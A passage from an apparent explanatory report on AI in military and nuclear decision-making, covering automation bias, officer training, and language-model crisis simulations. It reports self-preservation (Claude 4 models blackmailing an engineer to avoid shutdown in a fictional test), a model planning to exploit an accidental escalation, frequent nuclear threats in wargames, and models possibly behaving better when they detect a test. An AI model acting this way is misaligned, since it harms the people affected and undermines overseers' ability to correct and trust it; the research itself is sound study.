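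People were involved at every stage of this case, including the end, when they stopped the boarding. As in the Gulf of Tonkin, a rule requiring human approval would not have helped. A rule requiring someone to check a chatbot's conclusion against the original intelligence before anyone circulates it might have caught the error before any aircraft took off. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies.

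### The school in Minab

The same kind of failure can kill people in a war that has already begun. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to the Arms Control Association, the New York Times cited US officials as saying that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Military Times reports that sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had based the target coordinates on outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

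The role of the targeting software is less certain. The US military used Maven to identify targets in the campaign, but that does not establish that Maven chose the school or that nobody checked the target. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed humans rather than AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) cited a September Bloomberg report that an internal Pentagon investigation had found several causes, including old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. The two accounts are compatible if people trusted the software when they should have checked the data.

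The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it also remains unclear whether commanders started an optional vetting process that might have caught the mistake. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners can review targets well in advance, so whoever approved the school may have had longer than that, but a campaign on this scale still requires a great deal of checking before the strikes begin.

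Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. If Maven only rereads the old record, it will probably repeat the mistake. A recent satellite image would be a much better check, because it could show a playground that the record left out.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

Shanahan wants people to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons but thinks this leaves most of the problem unsolved. A launch decision comes at the end of a long process in which many systems influence what the leader believes. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many more, such as ordinary surveillance sensors and intelligence databases, are outside the nuclear system but feed information into it. If AI introduces an error in one of these, other systems may pass it on.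 The leader may not know that AI was involved, and Shanahan warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask.

Shanahan therefore wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The ship incident, only months later, resembled the danger he described. A chatbot outside the nuclear system influenced an assessment about nuclear components, and officials learned of its role very late. Labelling the cargo identification as AI-generated would have taken almost no effort and might have led the first reader to ask for the manifest. Labels would become less useful if every report carried one, which seems likely if analysts come to use AI routinely.

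Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises to keep a human in the loop can offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Even when a person has the final say, an AI system may generate false information, obscure how it reached a conclusion or be hacked. The person may also trust the system too much, through automation bias, or distrust it so much that they hesitate when a warning is real. A promise of human control does not limit how often that person's decisions may be wrong.

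Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to adopt such a limit, as regulators of nuclear power stations have done. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers use an event tree to estimate whether a design meets such a target. This diagram starts with one failure and follows each way it could lead to an accident. Saltini and Pan apply the method to an AI system that reports a threat that does not exist. In one branch, backup systems correct the data. In another, operators check the original sensor readings. In a third, both safeguards fail and the false threat leads to a recommendation to strike. The risk is the chance that the false threat arises multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails.

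They suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. That would be very hard to achieve with the warning system in the Bayes example, which raises about 0.037 false alarms a year. Its safeguards could all fail together no more than once in about 365,000 false alarms. If each check misses 10% of false alarms, meeting this limit would take six independent checks, because five would still let through one in 100,000. Completing six in the few minutes before missiles land seems implausible. This calculation assumes that any alarm that passes every check leads to a launch, although a sensible leader might still refuse. Even so, it gives some idea of how much a single human approval would have to accomplish.

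Credible numbers for this proposal would be hard to get. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no country has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their techniques have trouble with human and organisational failures, which were central to the ship case. They also criticise existing pledges for being hard to verify, but Beijing would find it at least as hard to verify an American calculation about secret command systems. They seem right to reply that even a failed attempt would be worthwhile, because it would reveal how little the pledges guarantee. Drawing the tree for a real system would also show which safeguards depend on the same data, even if nobody could put reliable numbers on the branches.

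The best defence of human approval is that people have refused to act when they should have refused. A machine programmed to retaliate when the screens showed an attack would have launched in 1979, and perhaps in 1980 and 1983. People rejected all three alarms and also called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. A person can notice that a situation makes no sense even when every instrument is working as designed. Petrov, for example, used an argument that nobody had programmed into the warning system.

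This is a good argument against removing people, but a weaker one for relying on their approval alone. The officers who rejected the American alarms had working sensors to consult, and the officials who stopped the boarding had the underlying intelligence. People with less time or worse information have approved mistaken attacks, as in the Gulf of Tonkin. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending. The captain had the authority to fire and gave the order, but he needed the computer's record as an independent check on the crew's reports.

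The *Vincennes* case also shows where Shanahan disagrees with Saltini and Pan. They judge a command system by its chance of accidental launch, whether or not a person is in the loop. By that standard, an automated system with a good enough record could in principle be acceptable. Shanahan would reject it however well it performed, because he thinks the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain a human responsibility. The disagreement makes little practical difference for nuclear launch today, since nobody could demonstrate that an automated system was safe enough. It matters more for a warship's guns, where engineers can run thousands of tests and a machine may make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew.

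## Training and education, and how far they help

Several scholars of AI and war recommend teaching people to use military computer systems better, to prevent mistakes like the one on the *Vincennes*. Experiments give this approach some support, but the gains so far are modest, and the best evidence for them comes from tasks in which people could check the machine's output themselves.

### Who would learn what

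Several groups influence whether the patrol boat near the disputed reef starts a war by mistake. Developers write its software. Integrators connect that software to the navy's radars and decide what the officer ashore will see. The officer decides whether the boat may fire. If it does fire, political leaders decide what to do next, and the public may push them towards war or away from it.

In a brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs from a project funded by the Australian government, Erskine focuses on leaders. Erskine fears that they will treat software as if it could take responsibility for a decision to go to war, and that they will read too much certainty into its predictions. Erskine recommends teaching them that these systems work by statistical inference, lack understanding and judgement, and produce "data-driven guesses".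 A president shown an 87% chance of attack could then ask which past cases the estimate was based on.

Other briefs in Erskine's collection focus on people lower down. Yee-Kuang Heng, who teaches public policy in Tokyo, worries that efforts to train better models will crowd out the training of analysts. Heng wants analysts to get used to questioning AI output before a crisis. The sociologist Jenny Davis proposes "experts-in-the-loop", where senior officers and intelligence specialists make the core decisions, rather than technicians who mainly know the software. The experts would learn the basics of AI while keeping up their own subject. Someone who has watched Chinese patrol boats for 20 years, for example, may recognise a steering fault that a software engineer would miss.

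*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) also considers developers and integrators. Developers often know little about politics or military operations, while the politicians and officers who use their systems often know little about the technology. Integrators have to understand both, but few universities teach the two together, so Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training for integrators. They also rate how well each group can handle ten aspects of the work. They consider users weakest at interpreting a system's output, and think neither developers nor integrators know what to do when a system fails in an emergency. They base these ratings on their experience of advising technical specialists, not on tests.

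Their best example of poor integration is from 1942. Japanese naval messages repeatedly used the letters "AF" for a place that American codebreakers suspected was Midway. The Americans broadcast a fake message about a water shortage on Midway, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Better training might have led the Japanese to change their codewords, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

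Educating developers helps only if they know how people will use their product. Anthropic learned only afterwards that the US military had used its tools to plan a January 2026 raid into Venezuela, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. The same report found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the models might be the reason.

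Miah Hammond-Errey proposes dedicated technology courses for politicians. She also recommends research and media outreach to make people more aware of how far governments rely on AI in war. Voters who understand this could ask better questions when a government cites AI-assisted intelligence as a reason to fight. But intelligence about an attack is usually secret, so voters may learn of the software's role only after the war has begun.

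Hardly any of these writers propose education alone. Davis would also ban automating decisions to use force, Erskine wants software that reminds users of its limits, and Heng wants government bodies whose job is to challenge AI-assisted analysis.

### The aircraft experiments

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting tested 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers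 decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

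If individuals follow the same curve as they learn, a one-day course could make a complete beginner more likely to defer to AI. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared different people at a single point in time and didn't teach them about AI. The high-knowledge end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching to the AI's answer isn't always a mistake either, because it can replace a wrong answer with a right one.

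Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This fits Davis's view that people need to know their own subject as well as the software.

In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Across all trials in the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes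 to AI.

This is the best evidence that military education helps, but, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that education caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT existed or soon after its release.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public barely distinguished between the two. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, though an officer who does so is relying on whoever tested it. In this experiment the habit gave no protection, because the description did not indicate whether the advice was right.

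Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference between cadets and the public here, although training might be expected to reduce this error too. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Both figures seem too high, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

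*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military will draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated how much they would trust each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for a moderately precise system and 0.70 for the most precise kind. Officers also trusted AI more when it left people some control and when international rules governed it.

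These answers suggest that senior officers don't trust AI indiscriminately. But Lushenko measured only what officers said about trust, and one who favours human control in a survey might still accept a wrong recommendation when tired on a night shift. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. That preference seems reasonable, but the false report about the Chinese ship came from an intelligence analyst's chatbot.

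### Trained people who still follow wrong advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, largely in aviation and medicine. In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The cadet results are consistent with their conclusion if training reduces the bias without removing it.

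In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received the unaltered advice. The training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

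Davis is right to want experts, since long experience seems to protect people from wrong AI advice better than a short course does, but the protection is only partial. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

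Knowing that an AI system is wrong may not stop people from relying on it either. Defense One describes research at the Wharton business school in which people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Teaching the limits of AI would do little for people who already know them and accept its answers anyway.

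More accurate software can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its users accept 8% of its wrong recommendations, roughly the cadets' rate. Four in every 1,000 recommendations are then both wrong and accepted. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, users would have to accept 40% of the wrong recommendations to reach the same total. Better software is therefore still worth having unless it makes people check far less. But the remaining errors may be unusual ones that nobody has practised catching.

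### From the clinic to a crisis

It is hard to say whether such errors would be more or less common when war is possible. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, but a frightened and exhausted officer may be glad to let a machine decide. A doctor in a trial usually works alone on a written case, whereas a report of an attack passes through many people, who may catch the error or make it seem more credible. An enemy may also try to fool a warning system, which patients rarely do to a diagnostic program.

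People who decide whether to go to war get little practice at making that decision. The participants who identified aircraft had five rounds with immediate feedback, and a radiologist may learn from a later biopsy. Müller and colleagues point out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, there are few past decisions to learn from, and nobody can find out what would have happened if a leader had chosen differently. Wargames can provide feedback, but it depends on what their designers believe about war.

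The medical trials are therefore poor evidence of how often a general would follow an AI's bad advice, but they do suggest that people who have learned about AI's flaws and have strong reasons to be careful can still follow it.

### What training leaves out

Müller and colleagues want to educate developers, integrators and users, but concede that "no amount of education or technological improvement can prevent" the harm from an AI system that decides to go to war. They give no argument for this claim. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a well-trained commander might refuse to switch the system on, but education would still leave much of the danger in place.

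If a patrol boat can fire without human approval, its officer's training makes no difference once an encounter begins. The same is true of software that counter-attacks across a network automatically. Education can help only beforehand, for instance by persuading a developer to include warning shots or a commander to choose more cautious settings. But a commander who understands the risk may still have orders to enable automatic fire.

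Where a person does decide, training can't create time. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong. If people accept 18% of the wrong ones, as the public did in the aircraft task, they accept nine bad recommendations a day. At the cadets' rate of 8%, they accept four. The general formula is

accepted errors = N × e × f

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and f is the share of wrong ones that people accept. If the daily number rises to about 2,200, the trained staff also accept nine. And this assumes that they check each recommendation as carefully as before, which is unlikely if they have less time for each.

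Military AI can easily increase the workload by that much. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An armed force could use the freed staff to check targets more carefully, but also to strike more targets.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one, and argues that either can erode human control over AI-assisted decisions, including decisions to go to war. An incoming missile would create an inherent shortage, and a commander's demand for more targets by noon would create an induced one. Training can't delay the missile's arrival, but it might help an officer explain why the noon deadline is dangerous, which would help only if the commander listened. Neil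 Renic, in Erskine's collection, suggests using virtual reality to test how decisions get worse as time runs short. That would be a good use of training exercises, because it could show commanders what minimum time to set for checking.

Training also can't supply independent information. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants could not tell whether the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they measured automation bias, so the cadets' low error rate comes entirely from rounds where the answer was visible on the screen. An officer with a single corrupted radar feed is in the same position as a cadet in the harder rounds. A good course would teach the officer to notice this and ask for another source, but that only helps if another source, such as a second radar, is available.

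A country's training programme doesn't bind its rivals. Even if American officers learn to treat apparent attacks sceptically, Chinese systems may still overreact to an American boat. As in the flash-war model, accuracy on one side isn't always enough to stop an escalation. Both governments could train their officers well, and each would benefit if the other did, but neither could be sure what the other was teaching.

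Training doesn't change what organisations order or reward. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of relying on the automated settings. A trained operator who follows such a practice isn't necessarily biased. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis warn that states could create the same problem in decisions about war by cutting the time set aside for checking predictions.

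A leader who already wants a war might understand perfectly that an AI prediction is a guess and still use it to persuade the cabinet. An adviser who knows the prediction's limits can object, but Müller and colleagues note that powerful users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. They compare this to Congress, which had the money, buying tanks that the US Army did not want, even though the Army's experts knew what they needed.

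### Why institutions still need educated people

Education still has some value despite these limits. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, rejects the belief that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. If people hand over more of their thinking to machines, as the paper describes, their institutions will have the same weakness. A rule that analysts must check a chatbot's claim against the original intelligence works only if they know how to check it. Shanahan's proposed label for AI-generated assessments would mean little to a minister who did not know how such systems go wrong.

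Good rules may also depend on education. Legislators who don't understand the difference between software that blocks an intruder and software that strikes back are unlikely to ask which kind the navy has bought. The integrator who knows that two warning displays depend on the same radar may be the only person able to tell a minister that the second display doesn't independently confirm the first.

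The claim that education is necessary but not sufficient is mostly right. It holds for safeguards that depend on human judgement, such as approving a strike or questioning a warning. Some other safeguards work without education. A patrol boat built without a gun can't open fire, however little its operators know. There is also reason to be suspicious when a government offers training instead of changing its procedures, since training is usually cheaper and less disruptive but isn't enough on its own.

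Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best way to reduce automation bias is to make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. These findings support practice on the actual system, with planted errors and a second source to consult, more than a general lecture on how AI works. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. Armed forces would have to run such drills on separate computers to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979.

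## How language models behave in simulated crises, and attempts to make them more restrained

Developers can try to make an AI model's advice more cautious, as an alternative to training officers to question it. Researchers test how cautious the advice is now by giving imaginary crises to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models threaten to use nuclear weapons fairly often, but how often they go on to use them depends heavily on the design of the exercise.

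### How a crisis simulation works

A program sends a language model a written description of a crisis, including the forces and aims of the country the model represents and what the other side has just done. The model picks an action from a fixed list, which might range from offering a ceasefire to launching a nuclear strike. Researchers score each action by its severity. The program then works out the consequences, updates the description and prompts the model for its next action. Each cycle is called a turn, and a complete game is called a run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same crisis can end differently each time, and researchers usually repeat it.

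In an influential study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight countries in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. The model could choose from 27 actions, scored for escalation from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only one whose developers had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the answers those people prefer.

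### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. The models could choose from 30 actions, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They received descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The percentages below are the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

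| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Limited nuclear use" | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In all 21 games, at least one side used nuclear signalling, which means announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 20 of them, at least one side escalated to "limited nuclear use" (a tactical strike on a military target) or higher. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

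Headlines about the study often failed to distinguish threats to use nuclear weapons from actual use. Payne separates them better, but counts those 20 games, or 95% of the total, as involving tactical nuclear use, which may be slightly too high. Two of the levels above "limited nuclear use" are threats, in which a country aims at cities or prepares a final strike without firing. A model that jumped from conventional fighting to one of these levels would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three occasions on which a model made such a threat before anyone had used nuclear weapons, so the true number is probably between 17 and 20 games.

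All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

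When an accident changed a model's move, only that model was told. It could have explained the accident in its next public statement, but models sometimes planned to exploit it instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would use its new reputation for recklessness to "solidify my territorial gains". A real system that reasoned like this after a malfunction would remove one of the few chances to stop the other side from retaliating.

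Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made a concession. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Eight of the 30 available actions were milder, including a symbolic gesture of restraint and a ceasefire proposal, and no model chose any of them.

The game's rules and scenarios both encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory, and threats against cities counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Models were told in one scenario that allies would defect from a leader who backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that never concedes under these conditions may just be playing the game well.

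But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across games with the same scoring. In the six games without a deadline, it reached "limited nuclear use" only once and lost every match against another model. In the eight with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six. Payne suggests that human feedback had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. The deadline may not be the only cause, since the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

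### Advice instead of play

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country, which is closer to how a government might use a model. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model chose one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every question five times, with the options randomly shuffled each time.

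Depending on the model, 8–22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat, but fewer than 2% recommended using nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it was also the most likely to advise no escalation (58%). A model's average severity can therefore fail to show a small number of extreme recommendations.

The answers were also unstable, with all five matching on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

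The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This may reflect countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect. The largest increase was about eight percentage points, for DeepSeek.

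### Changing only the language

A model's advice can also depend on the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on the last round of a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium". Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none and could not retaliate. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. A nuclear launch always guaranteed victory.

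In one version of the simulation, the model's side was already certain to win, so a launch was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, switching from English to Japanese cut its launch rate from 93% to 17%. When its side was losing, the language made little difference, and it launched in 97% of runs in English and 90% in Japanese.

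Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. When the prompt was in English and victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral consequences that were not in the prompt. Touchent suspects the difference arises because Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, but this is still a guess, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

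Translating every question into Japanese would be a poor safeguard. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more restrained in Japanese, but when its side was already winning, its launch rate rose from 53% to 100% in French and Portuguese. Perhaps more worrying, the seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%.

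### How much the exercise determines the answer

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition and reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in 64% of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns are independent. Its chance of using them at least once in a game of n turns is

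P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Over that many turns, the chance that one such player would use nuclear weapons at least once is 28%, and the chance that at least one of two such players would is 48%. So a model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike on any given turn could still launch one in many long games. But 28% is well below GPT-5.2's 64%, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the menu of actions.

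Menus also leave out sensible choices. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 19% of answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark has no option to ask for more information. This is a serious omission, because a careful officer would do that first after a doubtful warning, as the American officers did in 1979 and 1980.

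A more basic objection is that the models may be treating the exercise as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People who destroy cities in a board game would not do it in real life, and the same could be true of a model. However, a language model connected to a military network would also receive a written description of the situation, and it might not be able to tell a real crisis from an exercise. Conversely, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real crisis, so the simulations could understate the danger.

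It is also hard to say how people would have done, because neither Payne's game nor the benchmark had human participants. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and uses the recorded behaviour of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015 as its baseline. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but real leaders have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Experts in a wargame are a fairer comparison for a model because they are also only playing. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) takes its scenarios from simulations that teachers and professionals already run, which could make it easier to compare models with human players.

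No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision. The simulations are therefore most relevant to the advice that models might give leaders and their staff. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal, even if it almost never suggests a strike.

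### Cautious prompts and less randomness

Users can make a model more restrained without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They chose this model as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models governments would probably buy. They ran each version ten times.

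One remedy was to add a short passage, of about 50 words at most, to the prompt. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response cut the score by 28%. A summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%, so telling the model about the danger helped much less than making it consider how to avoid it. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none.

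The other remedy was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average score by 38%, and reducing it to 0.01 cut it by 48%. A simplified example shows why this might not always work. If r is the odds of one option against another at temperature 1, the odds at temperature T are

r(T) = r^(1/T)

Lowering a model's temperature makes it more predictable, which is safer only if its most likely action is safe. If a model holds fire 60% of the time and attacks 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of an attack to 31%, and at 0.01 the model practically never attacks. But if it starts with a 60% chance of attacking, the same changes raise that chance to 69% and then to practically 100%.

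Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They have a point that earlier studies made little attempt to restrain the models, and that a careful user might get much better results. But the countries still escalated over the 14 days under every treatment, and the simulation began in peacetime, without the imminent defeat that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Prompts are also easy to change. A commander who finds the advice too timid can delete the 50 words, and Elbaum and Panter want models to fit their users' needs rather than avoid escalation in every case. The improvement would last only if somebody had the authority to lock the prompt and check that nobody had changed it.

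### Does trained restraint carry over?

Alignment training, which aims to make a model act on the values and limits its developers intend, is harder for a user to remove. But nobody can train a model on every possible crisis, so restraint learned in one setting has to carry over to others.

Anthropic found that the safety training of its Claude 4 models, which consisted mostly of conversations, worked in conversations but did not carry over reliably to using tools. When given control of tools such as email in a fictional office, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model that gives a cautious answer about a naval stand-off might likewise behave differently when it controls a ship's weapons.

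*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to reduce this misbehaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the test lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include good ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

A very different kind of training worked just as well with far less data. Its examples showed the model giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than resisting a temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader check of behaviour than models trained on cases like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

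Training a model directly on cases like the test can therefore raise its score without making it much safer elsewhere. A model trained on Payne's scenarios until it stopped using nuclear weapons might have learned little more than how to behave in those scenarios. Teaching a model why restraint matters seems more promising. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, not military crises.

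In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results from training a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that made good choices. The model did better on questions similar to the documents, but in more realistic conversations and tasks it did about as well as a model trained on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, since OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow.

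Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) is also pessimistic, although Lindsey works at Anthropic and wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues. Lindsey thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. Restraint can evidently carry over in some cases, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will, so an armed force shouldn't assume that a model that behaves well in an office will also behave well in a war.

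The role a user assigns to a model may also affect how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model had partly stopped acting as the character its developers had trained. If so, a navy that gave the model a new name and told it to think like an admiral might unintentionally weaken its safety training.

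### Acting without permission

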